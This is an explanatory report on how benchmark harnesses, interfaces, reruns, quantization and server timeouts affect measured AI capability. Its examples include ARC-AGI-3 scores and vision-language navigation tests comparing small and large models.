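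Curves of this kind can't show harm from extra compute, because an attempt still counts as a success if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* likewise found that extra reasoning often made models wordier and more likely to hallucinate on perception tests. To detect such harm, evaluators need to run the model separately at each limit and score its final answer. They also need separate runs if the prompt states the limit, since a model told it has 50 steps may behave differently from one told it has 200.

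## Why did ARC-AGI-3 scores rise from under 1% to nearly 100%?

In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%. Models had improved greatly, but some of the earlier scores were also low because the harness discarded what the models had worked out. When the testers changed only how the harness kept its history, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 54.8% to 99.9%.

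### The games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks and competitions, describes the benchmark's design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may be able to use up to five keys, undo an action and select a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so speed doesn't matter.

Players of ARC-AGI-3 get no explanation of the game, including its rules and goal. They have to try things, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. Unexplained switches were enough to stop every model in Guruprasad and colleagues' mazes. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, so that knowledge from outside the game would be of little use.

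Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones, so a player that forgets what it learned on level one will struggle on level four.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which anyone can play and study. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test models through their developers' own services. The last 55 are fully private and are for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

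That is what the foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. This figure is on a different scale from the models' scores of less than 1%. OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the models' scale.

### How a slow solution scores

The score rewards solving a level in few actions. For each level, the foundation takes a fairly good human result as the baseline, such as the third-best of the four or five people who finished. Then

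level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

Beating the human baseline earns a small bonus, up to a cap. Reasoning costs nothing, because only actions in the game count. Suppose a level has a baseline of 20 actions, and the median human also needs 20:

| Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |
| More than 100 | 0%, because the test stops the model at five times the human median |

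In the launch paper's example, a model takes 100 actions where a human takes 10, and so scores 1%. In the official test, the model would probably not get that 1%, because the test would stop it after about 50 actions.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with six levels, the levels are weighted 1 through 6, for a total of 21. A model that finishes the first level in twice the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores 25% × 1/21, or 1.2%, for the game. If it does this in a third of the games and completes no levels in the rest, its overall score is only 0.4%, which is about what the best models scored at launch.

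Squaring can give very different scores to two models that both finish a level. On one public level that depends on a mirror rule, Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the rule by the fifth frame and finished in 24 actions, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Opus 4.7 took 136 actions and never stated the rule. Under the formula, Opus 4.7 would earn roughly 3% of Opus 4.8's credit for the level.

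### Text grids instead of pictures

According to OpenAI, the official harness responds to each action with only a text version of the grid and the current level, so the models receive no images. ARC Prize's testing policy also allows models that cannot take images. Therefore, neither a low score on ARC-AGI-3 nor the rise to 100% is evidence about how well VLMs see.

Models given a text grid have to find objects and movement in 4,096 symbols, while a human tester sees coloured shapes on a screen. This could have held some models back, but by the summer systems had solved the public games both with text grids and with images. NVIDIA completed all 183 public levels using Claude Opus 5 and text grids. It reports that VISTA, another system, also completed them with Opus 5. VISTA's main version uses 512 by 512 pixel images.

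### Scores from March to November 2026

Most of the later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list that doesn't include the harness or the reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much a model thinks). GPT-5.5's score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the two scores on public games come from OpenAI.

| Date | Model | Harness | Task set | Effort | Score |
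|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, original prompt | Semi-private | Max | 0.50% |
| Before June | GPT-5.5 | Official, original prompt | Semi-private | Not stated | 0.43% |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official, new prompt | Semi-private | High | 1.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | Max | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | High | 30.16% |
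| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | Max | 13.3% |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | Max | 38.3% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | High | 54.8% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | Max | 62.7% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | High | 99.9% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | Max | 98.6% |
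| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not stated | Semi-private | Not stated | 72.44% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | Semi-private | Not stated | 97.46% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | Semi-private | Not stated | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | Semi-private | Not stated | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 (Astra and Sol) | Not stated | Semi-private | Not stated | 100.00% |

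The launch scores are slightly uncertain, but the best model scored 0.5% or less in both sources. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 at 0.25%, while the April revision of the launch paper gives Opus 0.50%.

The missing harness labels matter more. The list gives the GPT-6 family 99.95%, which fits Astra's result with the Provider Adapter but is far above its 62.7% with the Standard harness. The list therefore seems to show each family's best result, whatever the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol share an entry, so either model or both could have scored the 100%.

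### The official prompt changed in June

At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt mentioned that the model's whole reply would be carried to the next turn. A model could leave itself notes in its reply, but only if it inferred this from the prompt.

ARC Prize later noticed that the GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, replied with only an action, leaving themselves no notes. From June 1, ARC Prize used a new prompt, explicitly inviting models to write notes to carry forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000.

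The launch scores of GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%) therefore partly reflect the prompt. Both models might well have scored higher with the new prompt, though perhaps not by much. Judging from ARC Prize's description, Opus 4.6 did think aloud in its replies but still scored only 0.50%.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, scored 7.8% on simple puzzles. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the company found.

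Models like Sol generate private reasoning before they reply, and the official harness discarded it after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells and takes at least one character per cell, so the history could hold at most 42 grids. NVIDIA's agent, which is about as efficient as any, averaged 36 actions per level on the public games. The history in the official harness could therefore hold little more than one level of play, although the games require a model to combine lessons from all their levels.

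OpenAI changed both things:

- Retained reasoning. The harness keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, so Sol can build on earlier conclusions.
- Compaction. The harness summarises older history instead of discarding it.

On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The drop in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation, since a model that retains the rules has less to work out on each turn.

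OpenAI reports only the settings' combined effect, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. OpenAI also stood to benefit from the result, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

The Decoder's news article *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made a less sound comparison, between Sol's 38.3% on the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. The semi-private games were harder for Sol, which scored 7.8% on them with the official harness, compared with 13.3% on the public games. If the two settings had raised Sol's score by the same proportion on both sets, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score.

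François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. He still ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the model company's own features to preserve private reasoning between turns and compact long conversations. The preserved reasoning passes through the harness in a form ARC Prize can't read.

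ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses on the semi-private games at several levels of effort:

| Effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

At high effort, the scores differ by 45 points even though the model and the games are the same, and a difference that large over 55 games could not be luck. The differences within the Provider Adapter column could easily be luck, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

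More effort raised the score by 24 points in the Standard harness but made no clear difference in the Provider Adapter. Extra thinking may partly make up for lost memory, although the adapter scores also had almost no room to rise. More effort also cost less, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, reports that Astra still scored 96.7% through the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. At that setting, there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. Most of the benefit may have come from compaction and an intact conversation, or Astra may have done its thinking in the visible replies. A run with only one of the two features would settle the question.

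TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness and maximum effort for both models, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%.

Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's testing policy, so strictly enforcing the cap would have hidden these results.

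### Harnesses for the public games

Independent developers reached high scores much earlier, but on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores, including 99.0% for a coding agent in mid-July at a cost of $400. The best official score at the time was 7.78%.

Many of the best agents write a small program that imitates the game. The agent checks the program against its recorded frames, corrects it, and then searches for a solution inside it. The score counts only actions in the real game, so actions tried in the program don't affect it. Models in the official test can't do the same, because ARC Prize gives them no way to run code.

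Anyone can study the public games in advance, and a developer's knowledge of them can end up in the harness. ARC Prize demonstrated this by deliberately putting as much human knowledge as possible into a harness, which scored 95.3%.

#### The Duke harness

Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its own action history with Python code. Their system solved all three public games they had to work with, in about as many actions as people needed. ARC Prize then tried the harness on the full public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0% both ways.

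These scores don't really support the claim *ARC-AGI-3* uses them for, that harnesses work on games their builders have seen and fail on others. The Duke team had three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, so TR87 was apparently as new to them as BP35. If so, the harness transferred to one unfamiliar game and not to another. The team's own figure for the whole public set, 50.2%, also suggests that the harness works on some games and not on others.

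The foundation also concludes from the 97.1% score that text grids and the available actions don't prevent a model from playing well. That's right for TR87, but the zero on BP35 remains unexplained. It could come from the model, the harness or the display.

#### Continual Harness

*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the 25 public games once through Continual Harness and once through Hermes, a general agent framework, with the same information about the games each time. It scored 20.54% with Continual Harness and 8.25% with Hermes.

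Continual Harness lets the model save useful routines as code while it plays and call them again later. These saved routines produced 62% of all actions. At intervals, the harness also calls a model to reread the record of the game and correct the notes, the routines and the prompt. With Hermes, the model could also save routines but hardly ever did. There, 86% of its tool calls ran code, much of it one-off scripts that the model had to write again later.

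Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness, 70 against 64, but scored lower because it used more actions. On the levels they completed, Hermes averaged 15.3 times the human number of actions and Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times. Under the scoring formula, a level completed at 15.3 times the human number earns 0.4%, and one at 1.48 times earns 46%. Continual Harness also stopped at five times the human baseline, as the official test does, while Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions. Hermes would have completed fewer levels under the official rule.

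#### Schema and repeated attempts

The developers of Schema, another harness, reported 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, in an announcement quoted by the Hacker News user westurner. Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9% on the same games in ARC Prize's test, so an easier task set can't explain the increase.

Some of the rise may be due to reruns rather than the harness. If the developers reran low-scoring games and kept the higher score, the average could only go up, even if the system was no better. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of completing a game perfectly on each attempt and otherwise scores zero. It would average 80% with one run per game, 96% if failed games were rerun once, and 99.2% if they were rerun up to twice.

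Reruns also undermine a score that is meant to measure efficiency. If a model wastes 100 actions on a 20-action level, then starts again and finishes in 20, it scores 100% when only the second run counts. Counting all 120 actions would give 2.8%. If the system keeps its notes from the failed run, the game is also no longer unfamiliar to it. Rerunning a game after a server crash is reasonable, but the decision to rerun should depend on the crash and not on the score.

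#### NVIDIA's 100%

NVIDIA's AVO was originally an agent for writing fast code for graphics chips. Its memory persists across conversations, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent stops making progress. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 100% on the public games and used 6,624 actions, about 12% fewer than VISTA.

In its headline, NVIDIA describes this as raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but further down it correctly warns against attributing the difference to AVO. The 30% score is from the semi-private games, at a different reasoning effort and in a harness without tools. AVO was also not entirely new to this kind of task, because NVIDIA had based parts of its interface on VISTA, which other developers had built for ARC-AGI-3.

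### Which changes raised the scores?

An easier task set can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 100%, since both scores are from semi-private games. But easier games do inflate the gap between official scores and those of independent developers. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and Sol's scores in July showed a similar pattern. According to the launch paper, the foundation made the public games easier on purpose. However, ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as the harder set and doesn't explain the change.

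Engineering for the benchmark doesn't explain the official rise either, because the official rules exclude it. That leaves the models and the way the harness keeps their history. For OpenAI's models at maximum effort on the semi-private games, three of the four combinations have a published score, and the fourth is the rough estimate from OpenAI's experiment:

| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
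|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 22% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The total rise is about 91 points. Replacing the model first credits 55 points to the model and 36 to the harness, while replacing the harness first credits about 15 to the harness and about 76 to the model. The split depends on the order because a stronger model makes better use of its memory. In either order, the better model accounts for more than half of the rise, and retained context accounts for a substantial part of the rest.

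The jump from Sol's 7.8% to Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in July is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning. But there was a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older service that lacked features Anthropic's service already had. If it had, some of the gap between the two companies' scores came from a difference in memory.

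The gains credited to better models may reflect training on similar puzzles as well as better reasoning. The foundation suspects that puzzles from its earlier benchmarks were in the training data, because Gemini 3 used their colour code without being told it. Public examples of ARC-AGI-3 have been available since March, so newer models may have trained on similar games. The semi-private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which limits how much such training would help, though it could still help.

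Some models still score near zero. In October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17%. In November, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines scored 2.55%, although it solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's previous test, which gives worked examples for each puzzle and requires no exploration. ARC Prize's list doesn't give the harness for these models. If they played without their earlier reasoning, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in July, their scores may be too low. But Sol could already make some progress on its own, so these models might not gain as much from keeping their reasoning.

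## Does one interface treat small and large models alike?

The same change of interface can raise one model's score by 38 points and leave another's almost unchanged, as Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Embodied Agents Take Control* when they tested large and small VLMs on following directions through buildings. An interface can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as their individual scores.

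### Two ways to move through a building

The main test, R2R-CE, uses photorealistic 3D scans of buildings. The model receives a written route and has to follow it to the end. It succeeds only if it gives the stop command within 3 metres of the goal. Every model attempted the same 100 episodes, a subset that other researchers had already used.

In the minimal interface, the model has two tools. One returns a single picture from a forward-facing camera. The other carries out up to 50 moves in a row, each of which is forward 25 cm, left 15 degrees, right 15 degrees or stop. This second tool returns no picture and doesn't report collisions, so the model must take another picture to see what happened. The average route is 9 metres long, which takes at least 36 forward moves plus turns. Each episode is limited to 500 moves, 200 calls to the model and 40 minutes.

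The waypoint interface replaces the primitive moves with a choice of up to five places the robot can walk to. A separate neural network, trained in advance for this task, proposes these places from depth readings in twelve directions. The model receives four pictures (left, front, right and back) with the places marked as numbered circles. It picks a number, and the software turns the robot and walks it there.

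### A difference of differences

This table shows eight of the twelve models that Zhou and colleagues tested both ways. Scores with a decimal are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Model | Primitive moves | Waypoints | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5% | 43% | +38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7% | 44% | +37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 67% | +21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0% | 59% | +10 |
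| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 69% | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 70% | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 83.7% | +1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 81% | −2 |

To measure how differently the interface affects two models, subtract one model's change from the other's. For Qwen3.5-4B and Fable 5.1:

interaction = (43 − 5) − (81 − 83) = 38 − (−2) = 40 points

Waypoints raised the small model's score by 40 points more than the large model's, which shrank the gap between them from 78 points to 38. If the interface had affected both models equally, the interaction would be zero and the gap would be the same with or without waypoints.

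The difference is too large to be explained by luck, since its standard error is 7 or 8 points with 100 episodes per run. A lack of room for improvement can't explain it either, because Fable 5 started at 68.3% and gained less than a point.

"Small" and "large" are approximate labels here because companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models. Models that did worse with primitive moves generally gained more. All eight that scored below 60% gained at least 8.7 points, and the four that scored above 60% changed by two points at most.

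### How much of the gain is hidden ability?

Qwen3.5-4B's 38-point gain combines the effects of several changes, so it doesn't show that the model could already navigate 43% of the routes and that the minimal interface hid this. The waypoint predictor finds the walkable places and the software covers the distance, so the model no longer has to do either. The model also sees in four directions instead of one. Because the predictor is a trained navigation module, the waypoint scores aren't strictly zero-shot, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

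Some of the help makes up for a flaw in the minimal interface, which reports a forward move as executed even when a wall or a piece of furniture has blocked the robot. In a model-assisted review of one Opus 5.5 run, Zhou and colleagues found such blocked moves in 10 of the 18 failed episodes. In one, the robot was still stuck at the same doorway after more than 100 moves. A menu of walkable places should prevent many of these collisions.

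Random guessing also works better when the model chooses from a list of places. A model that picks one of five walkable places at random will sometimes reach the goal, while one that picks primitive moves at random will mostly turn back and forth near the start. Two further runs would help show how much each factor contributes to the 38 points. One would choose waypoints at random, and the other would give the model the four pictures but keep the primitive moves.

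Another study suggests that part of the small model's weakness is real. In *Structure over Reasoning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on a different set of simulated buildings. At each step, they mainly asked the model how likely the goal was to lie in each direction and whether to stop. Ordinary software kept a map, combined the answers and chose the moves. With detailed instructions, this system reached the goal in 36.2% of episodes, compared with 27.1% for the best of four existing systems, which let the same model choose every move.

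Li and colleagues then tried thirteen ways of giving more decisions back to the model. For these tests they used a longer step limit, at which their system scored 42.1%. None of the changes reliably raised the score. Doubling the model's reasoning budget lowered it by 10 points, and having the model split the route into sub-goals lowered it by 12. When the model proposed where to go next, its choices were hardly closer to the goal than random ones. In the standard set-up, its reasoning ran out of tokens about half the time and the software then ignored it, which Li and colleagues think helped.

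They also removed almost all of the model's influence on direction, leaving the map, a preference for unexplored space and the stopping procedure. The system still scored 25.8%, well over half of its normal result. A navigation score can therefore depend heavily on the surrounding software, though we can't infer from this how much Qwen3.5-4B's score does.

### Decisions that a small model handles badly

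A harness can lower a model's score by adding steps the model must complete to get help. *Harness Compilation* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs of up to 9 billion parameters on questions about images. One test, InfoSeek, requires outside facts, such as which country a pictured dish comes from. The harness normally looked up a short fact card and showed it to the model. When the model had to request the card first, its score fell by 9.0 points. In a separate variant, the model had to name what was pictured before the harness would look it up, and its score fell by 13.3 points. The facts were available in every case, but the model often failed to get them.

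Tools can make a small model less accurate. On a test of judging depth in photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 82.3% alone and 73.4% when Fan and colleagues gave it the available tools with a plain instruction to use them. A fixed, human-written rule that turned the depth measurements into an answer scored 94.4%, but this is little evidence of the model's ability because the rule mostly determined the answers.

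An interface that suits one small model may not suit another. Fact cards helped all ten models that Fan and colleagues tried, but rules about which decisions to leave to the model transferred better to some models than to others.

### When a fixed workflow lowers a strong model's score

Other interfaces narrow the gap by lowering the stronger model's score. Zhou and colleagues ran seven models through two existing navigation systems, SmartWay and O2C-Nav. Both use waypoints, but a fixed program decides when to call the model and what to do with its answer. SmartWay (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a waypoint predictor with a model that chooses among the proposed waypoints and can backtrack.

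| Interface | GPT-5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive moves, model in charge | 46.0% | 82.3% | 83.0% |
| Waypoints, model in charge | 67% | 83.7% | 81% |
| SmartWay | 49% | 65% | 62% |
| O2C-Nav | 54% | 69% | 62% |

Compared with primitive moves, O2C-Nav raised GPT-5.5's score by 8 points and lowered Fable 5.1's by 21, so the gap between the models fell by 29 points, from 37 to 8. An evaluator who used only O2C-Nav would think the two models were nearly equal.

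Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger models do better when they direct the interaction themselves. The second row of the table suggests that this is true of GPT-5.5 as well. Replacing the model-directed waypoint interface with SmartWay, which uses the same kind of predictor, lowered all three models' scores by similar amounts, with GPT-5.5 losing 18 points, Opus 5.5 about 19 and Fable 5.1 19. GPT-5.5 still had a net gain only because it had gained 21 points from the waypoints, while the other two had gained almost nothing. This comparison is rough because the prompts and pictures also differ between the two interfaces.

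GPT-5.5's 8-point gain is uncertain. O2C-Nav ran only once per model, and GPT-5.5 scored 52% with primitive moves in another harness, just two points below its O2C-Nav score. Fable 5.1's 21-point loss is much more certain because it appeared in both workflows and Opus 5.5 also lost at least 13 points.

The results also apply only to these two workflows, not to hand-designed systems in general. In *NavProbe* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached 71.7% on a subset of R2R-CE with one navigation system and 61.7% with another. The studies aren't matched, but both scores are well above those of the same model with SmartWay and O2C-Nav.

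### Optional waypoints and a simpler harness

Zhou and colleagues also let models choose between waypoints and primitive moves at every turn. In a further version, they added a mapping system that estimates the robot's position and draws a map as it moves.

| Model | Primitive moves only | Waypoints only | Both | Both, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0% | 59% | 51% | 56% |
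| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 69% | 77% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

The four stronger models all did better with both options than with waypoints alone. Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the five, did best with waypoints alone. Choosing between the two options may have been an extra burden for Haiku, much as requesting a fact card was for the small models in Fan and colleagues' tests. But the 8-point difference comes from one run with each setup and could be due to chance. The researchers didn't report this comparison for Qwen3.5-4B, which would have been the most informative model to test.

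Changing the harness while keeping the primitive moves showed no such pattern. The main results for Claude and GPT models came from their developers' own harnesses. Zhou and colleagues replaced these with mini-swe-agent, a simple open-source loop of a few hundred lines. Across twelve models, score changes ranged from −8 to +8 points, and neither strong nor weak models clearly benefited more. Fable 5.1 went from 83.0% to 84%. So an interface change doesn't always favour strong models over weak ones, or the reverse, and evaluators have to measure whether it does.

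Most of the small differences in these tables need to be confirmed with repeated runs. When Zhou and colleagues ran a model three times with primitive moves, the standard deviation was between 1 and 5 points. Li and colleagues saw identically configured runs differ by up to 7 points, even though their model always picked the most probable token.

Some of the models may also have trained on R2R-CE, which has been public since 2020, and Zhou and colleagues can't check this for the closed models. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of such training only if it adds the same number of points under both interfaces. It would probably add more with the primitive moves, because they are the benchmark's standard ones, and that would make the interaction look larger than it is.

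### The argument from task demands

Before these experiments, Hu and Frank predicted that a hard test format would hurt small language models more than large ones. Their 2024 paper, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the idea from child psychology. A young child may know something and still fail a test because the question is confusing or requires too much memory. Psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands.

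They tested 13 open-weight text models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The demanding version asked the model which sentence was more correct. The simpler version asked nothing. It compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, and counted the answer as correct if the grammatical one was more probable. The difference between the versions is the demand gap:

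demand gap = performance on the simpler version − performance on the demanding version

Hu and Frank did the same for predicting the last word of a passage. On two reasoning tasks, they compared writing an answer with choosing between given answers. The demand gap generally shrank as models grew. The interaction between model size and test method, the same kind of difference of differences as in the navigation tests, was statistically significant for three of the four tasks. The exception was trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer. The Pythia models mostly didn't fit the pattern.

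The reasoning tasks share a weakness with the waypoint comparison. A model without the ability being tested would still show a demand gap, because it would choose correctly between two answers half the time but almost never write the right one unprompted. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% in both versions, but its result was only just significant (p = 0.046).

Philosophers who replied in the same year accepted the argument but limited the conclusions drawn from it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says the argument "cuts both ways", because a high score doesn't prove competence either if a model can get it with a shallow trick. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends the argument to comparisons with humans, who often get more instructions than the models do. It also adds limits on how much a model can compute before it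 answers as a second kind of obstacle.

Later tests confirm the pattern for small models but not for all large ones. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on sentences whose meaning depends on stress, such as "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY". Probabilities gave above-chance results for every model and better results than questions for the smaller ones. Several larger models did best when asked which of two sentences was better, and Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% that way. Pasternak attributes this to noise in the probabilities of such sentences, since models rarely write stressed words unprompted. When he replaced the capitals and other familiar markers with random symbols, the number of cases in which questions significantly beat probabilities rose from five to twelve.

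*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found a similar gap across 101 languages: models' probabilities often reflected grammatical knowledge that their answers did not. But *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) generally got better results from questions than from probabilities when testing inferences such as taking "some" to mean "not all". *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a study of 31 models, reports that requiring short answers can hurt large models more than small ones, enough to reverse their ranking.

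All of these studies used text alone. They make it plausible that awkward interfaces hurt small VLMs most, but they don't show which VLM scores are too low.

### What evaluators can do with open weights

Hu and Frank could not test closed models because their method needs the probability of every token, which the closed services didn't provide. With open weights, an evaluator can read those probabilities, choose the decoding method and keep the same version for years. Tools such as VLM-Lens, presented in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025), also extract a VLM's internal activations, which may contain information missing from its answer.

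Evaluators can also fine-tune open models, as Chen and colleagues did for robot control. Fan and colleagues compared fine-tuning with improving the harness. With 100 practice questions, improving the harness gave better results on all three tasks they compared. With more training data, fine-tuning could match or beat the improved harness, and on questions about slides, combining the two worked better than either alone.

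Open weights also make it easier to check published results. Li and colleagues reran an existing navigation system with the same small model and the released code, and got 27.1% instead of the published 42.2%. Because the published routes were much longer, Li and colleagues suspect that the original test allowed more steps.

A closed service controls more of the interface itself. Zhou and colleagues describe several examples:

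- OpenAI's Codex harness manages its own history and updates itself. Evaluators can't remove its built-in product instructions or limit the number of model calls.
- One version of Anthropic's harness resent every earlier picture on each turn and read 328,000 input tokens in an episode of 25 turns. A later version, with a newer model, read 80,000 in the same episode.
- Default reasoning effort differs between models, and the labels aren't comparable between companies. Raising it to the maximum took Fable 5 from 68.3% to 78%.

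Opus 5.5 does seem to be better than Opus 5, even allowing for the change in how Anthropic's harness manages the history. Through mini-swe-agent, which resends the whole history for both models, Opus 5 scored 69% and Opus 5.5 scored 80%, almost the same difference as in Anthropic's harness.

Closed services may also hide a model's reasoning, as the Provider Adapter did in the ARC-AGI-3 tests. An evaluator then can't tell whether a mistake came from misreading the picture or from a bad plan.

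Even simple settings can differ between the two groups. *VisualOverload* (2025), a test on crowded images, made most open models always pick the most probable token. For practical reasons, it exempted closed models and any models that gave useless output that way.

### Quantization and serving errors

People who run small models often quantize them, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Four billion parameters need about 8 GB at 16 bits each and about 2 GB at 4 bits. Li and colleagues ran their model at 16 bits, and its memory use peaked at 8.5 GB.

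Quantization rounds a model's parameters, which slightly changes the probability of each token. Usually the same token stays on top, but if two are nearly tied, the model may turn left instead of right and see different pictures from then on. Suppose quantization lowers a model's success rate per step from 99% to 98%. On a task where 50 steps must all succeed, the success rate would fall from 61% to 36%. A low score from a quantized copy may therefore underestimate the original model. Evaluators should state the number format and rerun some of the tasks at full precision.

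Slow or unreliable servers can lower scores too. Zhou and colleagues ran the larger Qwen models, including the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, through Alibaba's service. Their calls took 11 to 19 seconds each, compared with 3 to 7 seconds for the Claude and GPT models, and 14% to 23% of their episodes scored zero because they reached the 40-minute limit.

Timeouts may also explain part of the waypoint effect. With primitive moves, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 41.3% and ran out of time in 23% of its episodes. If those episodes had succeeded as often as the rest, it would have scored about 54%, close to the 53% it scored with waypoints. Waypoint runs need fewer calls (about a third to just over half as many, for the Claude models with published figures), so they are much less likely to time out. The unfinished episodes were probably harder than average, so 54% is likely too high, but much of this model's 12-point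 gain could still come from avoiding timeouts caused by a slow server.

The published timeout figures don't include Qwen3.5-4B, but timeouts couldn't explain its whole gain. Even if a quarter of its episodes had timed out and all of those would otherwise have succeeded, its score with primitive moves would have been 30%, below the 43% it reached with waypoints.

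## How can evaluators tell a missing capability from failed elicitation?

A menu of waypoints raised Qwen3.5-4B's navigation score from 5% to 43%, but nobody knows how much of that gain came from the model's own ability rather than from the menu. Experiments can help show this, but evaluators first have to define "capability".

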